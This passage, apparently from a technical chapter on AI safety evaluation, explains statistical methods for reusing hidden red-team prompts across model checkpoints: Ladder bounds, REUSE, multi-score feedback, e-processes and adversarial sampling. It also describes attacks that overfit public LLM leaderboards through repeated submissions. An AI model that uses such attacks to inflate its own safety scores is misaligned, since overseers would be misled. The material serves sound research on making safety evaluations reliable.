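The bound comes from counting the possible positions of the improvements. The first checkpoint always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to compare it with. If the $j$-th improvement has just occurred, the other $j-1$ positions after the first test can fall anywhere among the remaining $T-1$ tests, so there are at most

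$$N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

possibilities. Each of them fixes one particular checkpoint, because the developer knew nothing else about the hidden prompts. If $\delta_j$ is the share of the error probability set aside for the $j$-th improvement, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give the margin

$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}.$$

Suppose the developer in the running example allows 50 tests and seven improvements, and divides the 5% equally among the seven. For the seventh improvement, $N_7 = \binom{49}{6}$, which is about 14 million, and

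$$\varepsilon_7 = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2 \cdot 13{,}983{,}816 \cdot 7/0.05)}{2000}} \approx 0.105.$$

The margin is about 5.3 points for the first improvement, 8.0 for the third and 10.5 for the seventh. All seven margins hold at once, so the developer can look up the exact scores after the search.

The limit on improvements makes these margins narrower than the 14 points for pass-or-fail results. The bound covers only the checkpoints that set a record, so it gives no guarantee for a rejected checkpoint that a developer later prefers.

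For low failure rates, Bertran and colleagues replace Hoeffding's inequality with a bound that accounts for the smaller variance. If the seventh record has a failure rate of 8% on the 1,000 prompts, this bound puts the true rate between about 3.5% and 14.9%, while Hoeffding's upper limit is 18.5%.

Bertran and colleagues tested whether withholding exact scores leads to worse models. Their research agents, based on Claude Opus, repeatedly edited training code on eight machine-learning tasks, including image classification, language modelling and reward modelling. On all eight tasks, agents with one-bit feedback did as well as or slightly better than agents with exact scores, as measured on data that the agents never used. On the five classification tasks, scores on the reused and untouched data differed by at most 1.9 points, within the margins.

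The agents with exact scores did not overfit either. The comparison is therefore good evidence that an agent can work with one bit per test, but it is not evidence that hiding the scores prevented any overfitting. (The same paper also tests whether very short prompts can reproduce an agent's results, which is a way to detect overfitting.)

A weakness of the rule is that it counts any improvement, even by a single prompt. If 50 checkpoints are equally safe, the first one sets a record automatically and about three more will do so by chance. These records count towards the limit of seven, and the developer continues training from checkpoints that are no better than the ones they replaced.

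### REUSE

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes REUSE, a method that accepts a new checkpoint only when there is strong evidence that it is better. REUSE was designed for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves, but it also fits checkpoint selection because the modification can be a change to a model's weights.

In each round, the developer submits $K$ candidates (here $K$ is the number per round, not the length of the whole list). REUSE compares each one with the current checkpoint on the same hidden prompts and either promotes one candidate or keeps the current checkpoint. The developer learns only this decision, not any scores or individual results. They may plan the next round using any other data that is independent of the hidden prompts.

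The comparison is a paired sign test, the one-sided version of the test applied earlier to a split of 30 to 10. Let $n_+$ be the number of prompts on which the current checkpoint fails and the candidate does not, $n_-$ the number on which only the candidate fails, and $M = n_+ + n_-$. If the candidate is no better, each disagreement favours it with probability at most one half. The p-value is therefore

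$$\pi = P\big(\text{Bin}(M, \tfrac{1}{2}) \ge n_+\big),$$

where $\text{Bin}(M, \tfrac12)$ is the number of heads in $M$ fair coin tosses.

What remains is to decide how small $\pi$ must be. Suppose that $p$ promotions have occurred before round $t$. They can fall in any $p$ of the previous $t-1$ rounds, and each can have promoted any of $K$ candidates, so there are $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ possible histories. Each history fixes the current checkpoint and $K$ new candidates, which makes $\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}$ possible comparisons. Sun and colleagues divide the permitted error among them, so that each comparison has a budget of

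$$\delta_{t,p} = \alpha \cdot w_t \cdot v_p \cdot \frac{1}{\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}, \qquad w_t = \frac{1}{t(t+1)}, \qquad v_p = \frac{1}{(p+1)(p+2)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the permitted error probability for the whole process, such as 5%. The weights $w_t$ divide it among the rounds, and the weights $v_p$ divide it among the possible numbers of promotions. Each infinite series of weights sums to 1, so the developer does not have to fix the number of rounds in advance. By the union bound, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every promoted checkpoint is truly better than the one it replaced.

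REUSE allocates part of each budget, half by default, to the sign test. The rest goes to a lower confidence limit on the size of the improvement. Adding up these limits gives a guaranteed minimum for the total improvement since the start. The developer must not see this minimum until the search has ended.

#### A worked case

Take 1,000 hidden prompts, one candidate per round and $\alpha = 0.05$. In round 10, after two promotions, there are $\binom{9}{2} = 36$ possible histories, and the budget for the comparison is

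$$\delta_{10,2} = \frac{0.05}{110 \cdot 12 \cdot 36} \approx 1.05 \times 10^{-6}.$$

If the candidate and the current checkpoint disagree on a share $d$ of prompts, Sun and colleagues give the smallest detectable improvement as approximately

$$\Delta_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \cdot 0.1 \cdot 14.46}{1000}} \approx 0.054$$

for a disagreement of 10%. The true failure rate would have to fall by about 5.4 points, for example from 8% to 2.6%. The formula is exact only as the number of prompts grows. With 100 disagreements, the sign test requires a split of at least 75 to 25, which a candidate with a true gain of 5.4 points achieves about 70% of the time. For a 90% chance, the gain has to be about 6 points. If the developer had planned only this one comparison, a split of 59 to 41 would have been significant at the 5% level.

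The requirement becomes stricter as the search continues. At the same rate of disagreement, the smallest detectable gain is 3.2 points in the first round and 8.0 points in round 50, after six promotions. Testing eight candidates per round instead of one would raise the 5.4 points to 6.4.

A safety suite must also contain enough prompts that the current checkpoint fails. Even a candidate that never fails where the current checkpoint succeeds needs at least 21 wins to pass in round 10, so if the current checkpoint fails on only 20 of the 1,000 prompts, no candidate can replace it, however safe. A developer working with failure rates of 1% or 2% therefore needs a larger or harder suite.

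Some of this strictness is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues consider a broad class of rules that promote a candidate when its standardised advantage exceeds a threshold. They prove that if the threshold rises too slowly with the number of promotions, a developer who sees only the promotion decisions can eventually win promotion for a candidate that is no better than its predecessor. The developer builds this candidate by combining small features that happened to help on the hidden items, as in the majority vote of random guesses. The proof uses scores that can take many values between 0 and 1, so it does not settle the question for every pass-or-fail test.

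#### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a public data set, where the task was to recognise one type of forest cover. In each of 200 rounds, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, proposed up to eight changes to a conventional machine-learning program. The evaluation set stayed the same throughout a run and had either 2,000 or 10,000 items, with 30 runs at each size. A separate set of 50,000 items, which no method used, showed whether each promotion was a real improvement.

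In the table, the first figure in each cell is for 2,000 items and the second for 10,000.

| Rule for promotion | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Final gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain on the evaluation set | 13.0 / 14.2 | 75 / 71 | 7.04 / 7.19 points |
| Significance test at 5% for each candidate | 6.4 / 8.1 | 4 / 3 | 6.45 / 7.23 points |
| The 5% divided equally among 1,600 possible tests | 1.3 / 6.5 | 0 / 0 | 2.35 / 6.90 points |
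| REUSE | 3.2 / 5.9 | 0 / 0 | 7.02 / 7.19 points |

REUSE made no false promotions and ended with about the same accuracy as the rule that always took the largest gain. The worst of four other rules without a significance test made 89 false promotions out of 429 with the smaller evaluation set.

The results do not show that counting histories made the difference. Dividing the 5% equally ignores how later candidates depend on earlier results, and it also produced no false promotions. REUSE had another advantage with the smaller set because it first screened candidates on 20,000 development items and submitted only those that looked clearly better there, while the other methods tested their candidates on the evaluation set in every round. In ten further runs, REUSE used the evaluation set only about four times per run. When Sun and colleagues instead submitted a candidate in every round, REUSE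 made only 1.0 promotion per run with 2,000 items and 3.3 with 10,000.

A separate test shows that the final check is useful. With only 500 development items and a looser screen, REUSE rejected all nine submitted candidates that were no better than the current system. None of its 47 promotions was false. Without the check, ten runs produced six false promotions.

False promotions did little damage here, since the rule that made 75 of them reached the same final accuracy. REUSE adds a reliable but conservative record of improvement. With 2,000 items, the guaranteed total improvement averaged 0.92 points, against a true gain of 7.02. A direct comparison between the final and original systems, with its own error budget, guaranteed 3.10 points.

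REUSE guarantees that each promoted checkpoint is better than the last, but not that its failure rate is acceptable. To bound the failure rate too, the developer can set aside some error probability and apply Hoeffding's inequality to every checkpoint that could be current after a given number of rounds and promotions. With one candidate per round, the number of these checkpoints is almost the same as for one-bit feedback, so the margin is too.

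### Suites that report several scores

The methods above assume one way to rank checkpoints. But safety suites often report several scores, such as a failure rate for each attack family, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, and a measure of unhelpfulness. The best checkpoint may then depend on whether a developer worries more about role-play attacks or needless refusals.

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies how this affects the Ladder's protection. In its model, every checkpoint has a profile of $d$ scores between 0 and 1, where lower is better. In each round, the developer submits a checkpoint and someone requests a weighting, which may change between rounds. The system then reports the best weighted score so far.

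They measure the difficulty with a quantity called frontier capacity, the largest number of profiles that can each become the best in turn, by at least a margin $\gamma$, under some permitted weighting. Formally, a sequence of profiles $b_1, \dots, b_m$ qualifies if for each $b_t$ after the first there is a weighting $w_t$ such that

$$\langle w_t, b_s \rangle - \langle w_t, b_t \rangle \ge \gamma \quad \text{for every earlier } b_s,$$

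where $\langle w, b \rangle$ is the weighted average of the scores in $b$.

Allouah and Duchi illustrate this with three profiles of two scores each. The first score could be the failure rate on attacks, and the second could be the share of harmless requests refused.

| Profile | Attack failures | Harmless requests refused | Weighting that makes it best | Lead over earlier profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
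| $b_1$ | 0.1 | 0.9 | (first profile) | – |
| $b_2$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | Both scores equally | 0.1 |
| $b_3$ | 0.9 | 0.1 | Refusals only | 0.3 |

Each of the three profiles leads in turn, by at least 0.1. If the weights had been equal throughout, $b_3$ would have scored 0.5 and would not have been reported.

With only one score, the best value can fall by 0.1 at most ten times, so the capacity at a margin of 0.1 is 11. If users may look at any one of $d$ scores but not at weighted averages of them, the capacity is $10d + 1$, or 51 for five scores. If they may choose any weighted average, the capacity can grow exponentially with $d$.

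#### Why a few scores can undo the protection

The Ladder is safe because it rarely reports anything new. But suppose a developer knows a long sequence of profiles that can each take the lead under some weighting. The developer builds a checkpoint close to each profile, but shifts its scores slightly according to the answer to some question about the prompts. The profile's lead is large enough that the checkpoint still ranks first after the shift, so the system must report its score. The developer then subtracts the known part to get the answer. The developer can repeat this with a new question every round, as if the system reported every score exactly as requested.

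Allouah and Duchi use this argument to derive how many hidden prompts are necessary in the worst case. For a fixed accuracy and any fixed number of scores, order $\log k$ prompts are enough for $k$ checkpoints, as with a fixed list. Once the number of scores reaches order $\log k$, order $\sqrt{k}$ prompts are necessary, the same as for answering arbitrary adaptive questions with noise. Between these two cases, the required number of prompts grows exponentially with the number of scores.

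Even if the system names the winner without giving its score, the developer can still estimate an unknown quantity. The developer can submit two checkpoints at a time, one that contains the unknown quantity and one with a known value, and see which wins. Each result shows whether the unknown quantity is higher or lower than the known value, so repeating the test with different known values narrows it down.

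This does not conflict with the bound for one-bit feedback, which relies on a limit of seven improvements. When the weightings change, a new checkpoint can win every round, so a limit of seven would soon stop the search. The theorem also does not identify a dangerous number of scores for 50 checkpoints, because it does not specify its constants and $\sqrt{50}$ is less than twice $\ln 50$.

Restricting the weightings helps considerably. If users compare checkpoints on one score at a time, the lower bound reaches order $\sqrt{k}$ only when there are about as many scores as checkpoints.

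#### The Frontier Ladder

Allouah and Duchi also give an algorithm, the Frontier Ladder, whose overhead depends on the frontier capacity. It keeps a list of profiles and adds a new one only when it is clearly better under some permitted weighting.

1. Start with a list that contains only the worst possible profile, in which every score is 1.
2. For each new checkpoint, calculate its scores on the hidden prompts.
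3. Find the weighting under which it improves most on the profiles in the list.
4. Compare this improvement with a threshold, adding random noise to the comparison.
5. If the improvement is large enough, add noise to each of the new scores and put the noisy profile on the list. Otherwise, leave the list unchanged.
6. Answer the requested weighting with the lowest weighted score in the list.

Step 3 has to consider every permitted weighting, not only the current one. Suppose the list contains the profile $(0,1)$ and the new profile is $(1,0)$. The new checkpoint is no improvement for a user who cares only about the first score, but a later user who cares only about the second would want it. If the system had discarded the new profile, it could not find that checkpoint for the later user.

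The noise serves the same purpose as in Thresholdout. The frontier capacity limits how many profiles the algorithm can add. For a fixed accuracy, the required number of prompts grows roughly with the square root of that capacity, or with $\sqrt{k}$ if a simpler method needs fewer prompts.

These are again growth rates with large constants. For 1,000 prompts and an error of 10 percentage points, the published formula requires noise with a standard deviation many times larger than the full 0% to 100% range. The Frontier Ladder explains which kinds of feedback require more test prompts, but a developer with an ordinary-sized suite cannot use it as specified.

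#### Attacks on four language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi tested whether several scores cause problems on real data by attacking four benchmarks that have published results for every question. These were HELM Capabilities and HELM Lite, both from the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models project; LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions; and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers models with public weights.

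The attack is a version of the majority vote described earlier and combines two existing models with complementary strengths. Each submission uses a new random rule to choose which model answers each question. After thousands of submissions, a majority vote among the rules that looked good from the feedback decides which model answers each question.

Allouah and Duchi compared two kinds of feedback. With record feedback, the attacker sees a submission's average score only when it is the best so far. With Pareto feedback, the attacker sees its score on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. They ran 250 trials on each benchmark, with 2,048 submissions for LiveBench and 32,768 for the others.

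The score gap in the table is the largest difference, at any point in a trial, between the published best average and the best average on held-out questions. The figure is the 90th percentile across trials, so one trial in ten had a larger gap. A false winner is a final system that ranks first among the original models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Score gap, Pareto | Score gap, records | False winners, Pareto | False winners, records |
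|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61.2% |

Pareto feedback was worse on every benchmark, and none of its final systems ranked first on the held-out questions. Record feedback also produced false winners in more than half of the trials on three of the four benchmarks. The Ladder's step size is meant to prevent this, and requiring a minimum improvement did help. With a minimum of 0.5 points on HELM Capabilities, the share of false winners fell to 8.4% with record feedback but only to 66.8% with Pareto feedback. Larger minimums reduced the share further but eventually hid real improvements.

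The attacker in these trials submitted thousands of random combinations and wasn't trying to improve a model. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. The results give a developer with 50 checkpoints reason not to assume that feedback showing only the checkpoints that are best at something is safe, but they don't predict how large the error would be.

### Choosing a feedback rule

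The developer first needs to decide how many rounds of training will respond to the hidden results. For two or three planned batches, the simplest method is to use separate prompts for each batch, which lets the developer see exact scores after each round. For a longer series, the hidden suite should return one bit per test. The one-bit Ladder suits a developer who needs an upper limit on the final failure rate, while REUSE suits one who needs every replacement to be an improvement. The original Ladder is useful mainly when others need to see a running score.

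The developer can combine several scores into a one-bit reply by using a rule fixed before testing, such as "accept the new checkpoint if its overall failure rate is lower, no attack family is more than 3 points worse, and it refuses no more harmless requests". The number of possible transcripts does not depend on how many scores the rule uses. If the first checkpoint starts as the current one and counts as the first acceptance, the bound for one-bit feedback applies unchanged. This works only as long as the developer's priorities stay the same.

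| Situation | Feedback from the hidden prompts | Guarantee with 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Two planned rounds of 25 checkpoints | Exact scores, separate prompts for each round | Margin of 8.7 points |
| Up to 50 tests, limit needed on the final failure rate | One bit, at most seven improvements | Margin of 10.5 points or less |
| Up to 50 tests, every replacement must be better | REUSE decisions, one candidate per round | Detects gains of about 8 points in round 50, after six promotions |
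| Up to 50 tests, running score needed | Ladder with steps of 5 points | Report within 20 points |
| Several scores with fixed priorities | One bit from a fixed rule, at most seven acceptances | Overall margin of 10.5 points or less |

The REUSE figure assumes that the checkpoints disagree on 10% of prompts. The margin in the last row applies only to the overall failure rate, and the margins for individual attack families are much wider. If the 1,000 prompts include 200 from each of five families, the margin for each family's failure rate is about 24 points after the seventh acceptance. It would be 15 points even for 50 checkpoints fixed in advance. A developer who needs a guarantee for each family needs more prompts, whatever the feedback rule.

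The developer also can't tell from one bit why a checkpoint fails. To find out, they need a separate set of development prompts on which they can read every response, compare attack families and try out changes. These prompts must be independent of the hidden ones. If both sets contain variants of the same templates, the development results also reveal what is in the hidden suite. The development prompts should also stay out of the training data, like the open set in Thresholdout.

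Development prompts can also improve the guarantee by reducing the number of hidden tests. Suppose the developer still trains 50 checkpoints but submits only the ten that look most promising on the development prompts, with a limit of three improvements. The one-bit margin for the third improvement is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2 \cdot \binom{9}{2} \cdot 3/0.05\big)}{2000}} \approx 0.065,$$

or 6.5 points, close to the 6.2 points for 50 checkpoints fixed before testing.

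## Testing with prompts written against the checkpoints

Limiting feedback restricts how much the checkpoints can adapt to the prompts, but an attacker can still adapt the prompts to the checkpoints. A stateless attack procedure avoids that problem because it carries no information from one seed to the next. Real attackers remember what worked, so a stateless test may understate how often they would succeed. If the developer lets the attacker learn during the test, a bound is still possible, but on a different failure rate.

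### An attacker that learns during the test

Suppose the developer fixes one checkpoint and lets an attacker run 1,000 tests on it, each with a newly drawn seed. The attacker may use everything it has seen so far. Let $L_t$ be 1 if the checkpoint fails on test $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\mathcal{H}_{t-1}$ be the complete record of the first $t-1$ tests. The conditional failure rate of test $t$ is

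$$p_t = P(L_t = 1 \mid \mathcal{H}_{t-1}),$$

the probability of a failure on the next seed, given what the attacker knows at that moment. For a stateless attacker, $p_t$ equals the rerun rate $R_A(c)$ on every test. For an attacker that learns, it changes as the test goes on.

The results are no longer independent, but given the record, the difference $p_t - L_t$ is still zero on average, however the attacker chose the attack. A running sum of these differences is a martingale, the mathematical model of a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality bounds this sum in three steps.

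1. Given the record, $p_t - L_t$ has mean zero and takes one of two values that are 1 apart. A lemma of Hoeffding's then gives $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda(p_t - L_t)} \mid \mathcal{H}_{t-1}] \le e^{\lambda^2/8}$ for every $\lambda > 0$.
2. Applying this to the last test, then the one before it, and so on back to the first gives $\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda \sum_t (p_t - L_t)}\big] \le e^{n\lambda^2/8}$. The proof for i.i.d. prompts uses independence here, but a bound that holds given the past is enough.
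3. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the sum reaches $n\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{n\lambda^2/8 - \lambda n \varepsilon}$. The best choice is $\lambda = 4\varepsilon$.

The result is

$$P\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^n p_t \ge \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^n L_t + \varepsilon\Big) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 3.9 points, the same as in the one-sided bound for i.i.d. prompts. If the checkpoint fails on 80 of the tests, the average conditional failure rate of the 1,000 attacks is below 11.9%.

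That average describes the attacks in this test, and the next attack can be far more dangerous. The earlier attacker never succeeds until it discovers a trick, then always succeeds. Suppose its chance of discovery is now only 0.1% on each seed, and it discovers the trick on seed 990. The checkpoint then fails on 11 of 1,000 seeds. The bound correctly puts the average conditional rate below 5.0%, since the true average is 1.1%. But the next attack is certain to succeed, whether it comes from this attacker or from anyone who has learned the trick from it.

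The bound is also useful only if each test's outcome is partly random. If the attacker replays a saved prompt and the checkpoint always gives the same answer, $p_t$ is either 0 or 1, and the bound adds nothing to the observed score. New seeds prevent this, and they also let the developer train the checkpoint in response to any earlier tests, as long as the checkpoint's own tests start after that training.

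With 50 checkpoints and 1,000 new seeds for each, the union bound raises the one-sided margin to 5.9 points. The 50 averages may still not be comparable. If the same attacker works through the checkpoints in order, it has had the most practice when it reaches the last one, which will tend to look the least safe. For a fair comparison, the developer has to reset the attacker to the same initial state before each checkpoint.

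### Stopping at any time

The margin of 3.9 points assumes that the developer chose the number of tests in advance. Testers often prefer to watch the results and stop once they are convinced. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) explain in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the number of tests is fixed beforehand.

Suppose a developer wants to show that a failure rate is below 5%. If the true rate is exactly 5%, the probability of 59 clean tests in a row is 4.8%, so such a run is convincing evidence at the 5% level. At most one failure in 93 tests is equally convincing. But a developer who checks after 59 tests and, if there was a failure, continues to 93 has a 7.5% chance of passing one of the two checks when the true rate is 5%. Adding more such checks raises the chance further.

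An e-process solves this problem. It is a running measure $K_t \ge 0$ of the evidence against a hypothesis. It starts at 1 and, if the hypothesis is true, has an expected value of at most 1 at whatever moment the tester decides to stop. One can think of it as the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the hypothesis at odds that are fair or worse if the hypothesis is true. Such a gambler is unlikely ever to become rich. Ville's inequality makes this precise:

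$$P\big(K_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t\big) \le \alpha.$$

A tester can therefore check $K_t$ after every test and reject the hypothesis as soon as $K_t$ reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting a true hypothesis.

#### Testing 1% against 5%

The simplest e-process is a likelihood ratio. Suppose the developer hopes that the conditional failure rate is about 1% and wants to rule out 5%. Each test multiplies $K_t$ by the probability of its result at 1%, divided by the probability at 5%:

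$$\text{no failure: } \frac{0.99}{0.95} \approx 1.042, \qquad \text{failure: } \frac{0.01}{0.05} = 0.2.$$

If the conditional failure rate is exactly 5%, the expected factor is $0.95 \cdot 1.042 + 0.05 \cdot 0.2 = 1$. At higher rates it is below 1, so the process stays valid against an attacker that learns. Without any failures, $K_t$ reaches 20 after

$$\frac{\ln 20}{\ln(0.99/0.95)} \approx 72.6$$

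tests, which means 73. One failure reduces $K_t$ to a fifth, and it takes about 39 clean tests to make up for that. With one failure, the developer therefore needs 113 tests in total, and with two failures 153. The fixed plan needed only 59 clean tests, so the freedom to continue after a failure costs 14 extra tests when there is none.

So far the argument only rejects the hypothesis that every attack had a conditional failure rate of at least 5%. On its own, that would allow a few harmless attacks among many dangerous ones, but the same test also bounds the average rate. Each factor equals $1 + 0.842\,(0.05 - L_t)$, with a conditional mean of $1 + 0.842\,(0.05 - p_t)$. If we divide every factor by its mean, the running product is a fair game, which has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the $p_t$ so far average 5% or more, the product of the means is at most 1, because a product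 of positive numbers is largest, for a given average, when they are all equal. $K_t$ is then no larger than the fair game. So 73 clean tests give 95% confidence that the average conditional failure rate of those 73 attacks was below 5%, though, as before, the next attack could have a higher rate.

A confidence sequence extends this to an interval. The tester runs one e-process for every possible failure rate and, after each test, keeps the rates whose e-process has not yet reached 20. With 95% confidence, the interval contains the true rate throughout testing, so the tester can stop when the interval is narrow enough.

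#### CELEUS

*CELEUS* (2026) is a method for evaluating one model on a large fixed pool when each verdict is expensive, for example because a person has to give it. It extends an ordinary confidence sequence by having a cheaper model predict the verdict on every item in advance, and by letting the tester select the items where a real verdict is likely to be most informative.

Selecting items this way would normally bias the average. To prevent that, each round produces the estimate

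$$\hat{S}_t = \frac{\text{verdicts so far} + \text{predictions for the rest}}{N} + \frac{\ell_i - \tilde{\ell}_i}{N q_t(i)},$$

where both terms in the first numerator are sums, $N$ is the size of the pool, $i$ is the newly selected item, $\ell_i$ its verdict, $\tilde{\ell}_i$ its predicted verdict, and $q_t(i)$ the probability with which the tester selected it. Dividing by that probability gives more weight to items that had little chance of selection. The estimate is therefore correct on average, given the past, even if the predictions are poor. Poor predictions only make the interval wider.

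In tests on three classification and question-answering benchmarks, *CELEUS* needed 54% to 62% fewer verdicts than a standard e-process to reach an interval 5 points wide. On MMLU, the number fell from 8,144 to 3,242. A version without predictions or targeted selection already saved 37% to 46%, so much of the gain came from using the fixed pool more efficiently. In a simulation, an earlier method that adapted to its own results missed the true value in 16.1% of runs instead of the intended 5%, while *CELEUS* missed it in 2.1%. In Hsu and Shekhar's experiments with a related method, however, choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than targeted selection.

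The guarantee requires a model fixed before the pool is drawn, an i.i.d. pool, one fixed verdict per item, and a minimum chance of selection for every remaining item. The tester may choose items adaptively, but nobody may write new ones in response to the model. The pool also has to be large, because the interval includes a Hoeffding margin for the difference between the pool and the distribution it was drawn from. With 1,000 prompts and half of the 5% error probability set aside for this margin, it is 4.7 points on each side, so the interval would be wider than 5 points even after a verdict on every prompt.

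### Random subsets of an adversary's prompts

Many developers collect attack prompts in one pool, regardless of who wrote them or which checkpoint they targeted. They then want to hold out part of the pool to compare several checkpoints. The held-out part is useful only if it represents the rest.

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, study this problem as a game. In each round, an adversary submits an item, a sampler decides at random whether to keep it, and the adversary sees the decision before choosing the next item. The adversary tries to make the kept items unrepresentative. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, point out that people also refine their inputs in response to earlier outputs without any malicious intent.

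To apply the game to checkpoints, let $E_c$ be the set of prompts on which checkpoint $c$ fails, so the share of prompts in $E_c$ is the checkpoint's failure rate. The kept prompts are an $\varepsilon$-approximation of the pool if, for every checkpoint under consideration, the failure rate on the kept prompts is within $\varepsilon$ of the failure rate on the whole pool.

For a finite list of $K$ checkpoints, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that this holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the sampler keeps

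$$k \ge \frac{2\,(\ln K + \ln(2/\delta))}{\varepsilon^2}$$

prompts by reservoir sampling. This method always keeps exactly $k$ items. It takes the first $k$, then accepts item $i$ with probability $k/i$, and removes a randomly chosen old item each time it accepts a new one. For 50 checkpoints and 1,000 kept prompts, the margin is 12.3 points.

#### Why VC dimension is not enough

The formula fails for an infinite class of checkpoints, such as all the models a training method could produce. In ordinary statistics, the VC dimension replaces $\ln K$. It is the size of the largest set of items that the class can divide into failures and passes in every possible way.

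An adversary can defeat sampling even when the VC dimension is 1. In one example, each prompt has a number between 0 and 1, and the class has one checkpoint for each threshold $a$, which fails on exactly the prompts numbered $a$ or lower. The VC dimension is 1 because no checkpoint can fail on the higher of two prompts and pass the lower one. The adversary first submits the prompt numbered 0.5. If the sampler keeps it, the adversary moves to the upper half of the range, and otherwise to the lower half. It then submits the midpoint of that half and repeats the process.

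Each new number is higher than all the numbers kept so far and lower than all the others. At the end, some threshold therefore separates the kept numbers from the rest, and the checkpoint with that threshold fails on every kept prompt and no others. If the sampler kept half of the pool, this checkpoint's failure rate is 100% on the kept prompts and 50% on the whole pool, however many prompts there are.

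Ben-Eliezer and Yogev consider the attack mainly theoretical, because the number of possible items has to grow exponentially with the length of the game. After 2,000 rounds, the numbers have about 600 decimal digits. A prompt could contain that many digits, but a real list of 50 checkpoints does not include a checkpoint for every threshold.

The usual proof starts with a fixed pool of prompts and lists every way the class can divide it into failures and passes. For $n$ prompts and a VC dimension of $d$, there are at most about $n^d$ ways, and a union bound covers them. The proof fails against an adaptive adversary because the later prompts depend on what the sampler kept, so there is no fixed pool to start from.

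#### Littlestone dimension

In *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) found the measure that does work. It comes from another game, in which an opponent names prompts one at a time and decides after each whether the checkpoint failed or passed. Each prompt may depend on the earlier decisions, so the possible games form a binary tree with a prompt at each branching point.

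The class shatters the tree if, for every path from top to bottom, it contains a checkpoint that gives all the answers along that path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters. As Dogariu and Yu (2023) note in their survey, *Robust Streaming, Sampling, and a Perspective on Online Learning*, it is at least as large as the VC dimension, because the VC dimension corresponds to using the same prompts on every path.

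With seven numbered prompts and all eight possible thresholds, the opponent can ask about prompt 4, then 2 or 6, then an odd-numbered prompt next to that one, halving the remaining thresholds each time. All eight combinations of answers are possible, so the Littlestone dimension is 3. With a threshold at every real number, the opponent can keep halving the range of thresholds forever, so the dimension is infinite. A list of 50 checkpoints has a Littlestone dimension of at most 5, because a tree of depth 6 would need 64 different checkpoints.

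Alon and colleagues proved that random samples stay representative against every adaptive adversary if and only if the Littlestone dimension $d$ is finite. The number of kept items needed is at most of order

$$\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

the same formula as for i.i.d. data, with the Littlestone dimension in place of the VC dimension. They call this an adversarial law of large numbers. It holds for reservoir sampling, for keeping a random set of positions, and for deciding on each item with a separate coin flip.

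The core of the proof replaces the fixed list of divisions with a list of rules. Each rule takes the prompts one at a time and predicts a pass or a failure on each from the prompts so far. About $n^d$ rules are enough that, for every checkpoint in the class and every sequence of $n$ prompts, some rule predicts all the checkpoint's passes and failures correctly. The list of rules does not depend on the sampler's decisions, so a union bound works again, with a martingale inequality for each rule. This argument leaves an extra logarithmic factor, which Alon and colleagues remove with a more technical argument.

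### Holding back prompts by coin flip

For a fixed list of checkpoints, these ideas lead to a simple procedure with explicit constants.

1. Before collecting any prompts, the developer fixes the list of $K$ checkpoints and the size $n$ of the pool.
2. Red-teamers attack whichever checkpoints they like and submit their prompts as they finish them.
3. Before anyone else uses a new prompt, a program flips a fair coin. Heads sends the prompt to the hidden set, and tails sends it to the open set.
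4. The red-teamers may see the result and adapt their next prompts to it.
5. After $n$ prompts, the developer runs each checkpoint on the hidden set and estimates its failure rate on the pool as twice the number of hidden failures, divided by $n$.

Let $F_H$ and $F_O$ be the numbers of hidden and open prompts on which a listed checkpoint fails. The estimate is $2F_H/n$ and the true rate on the pool is $(F_H + F_O)/n$, so the error is $(F_H - F_O)/n$. Each prompt that causes a failure adds 1 to $F_H - F_O$ or subtracts 1, with equal probability, because the coin has no connection to the prompt or to anything that happened before. The difference is therefore a martingale. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality and the union bound give

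$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2 \cdot 50/0.05)}{2000}} \approx 0.087.$$

With 2,000 prompts, about half of them hidden, the estimates for all 50 checkpoints are within 8.7 points of their true values, with 95% confidence. This margin is modestly wider than the 6.2 points for 1,000 i.i.d. prompts, but it holds under any dependence between the prompts, even if red-teamers wrote some of them specifically to defeat one of the checkpoints.

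The guarantee applies to the collected pool but not to later attacks. If red-teamers submit only prompts that worked on checkpoint A, the hidden half will have the same bias. In the earlier example, A would still score 100% and B 30%, even though they were equally safe on the original drafts.

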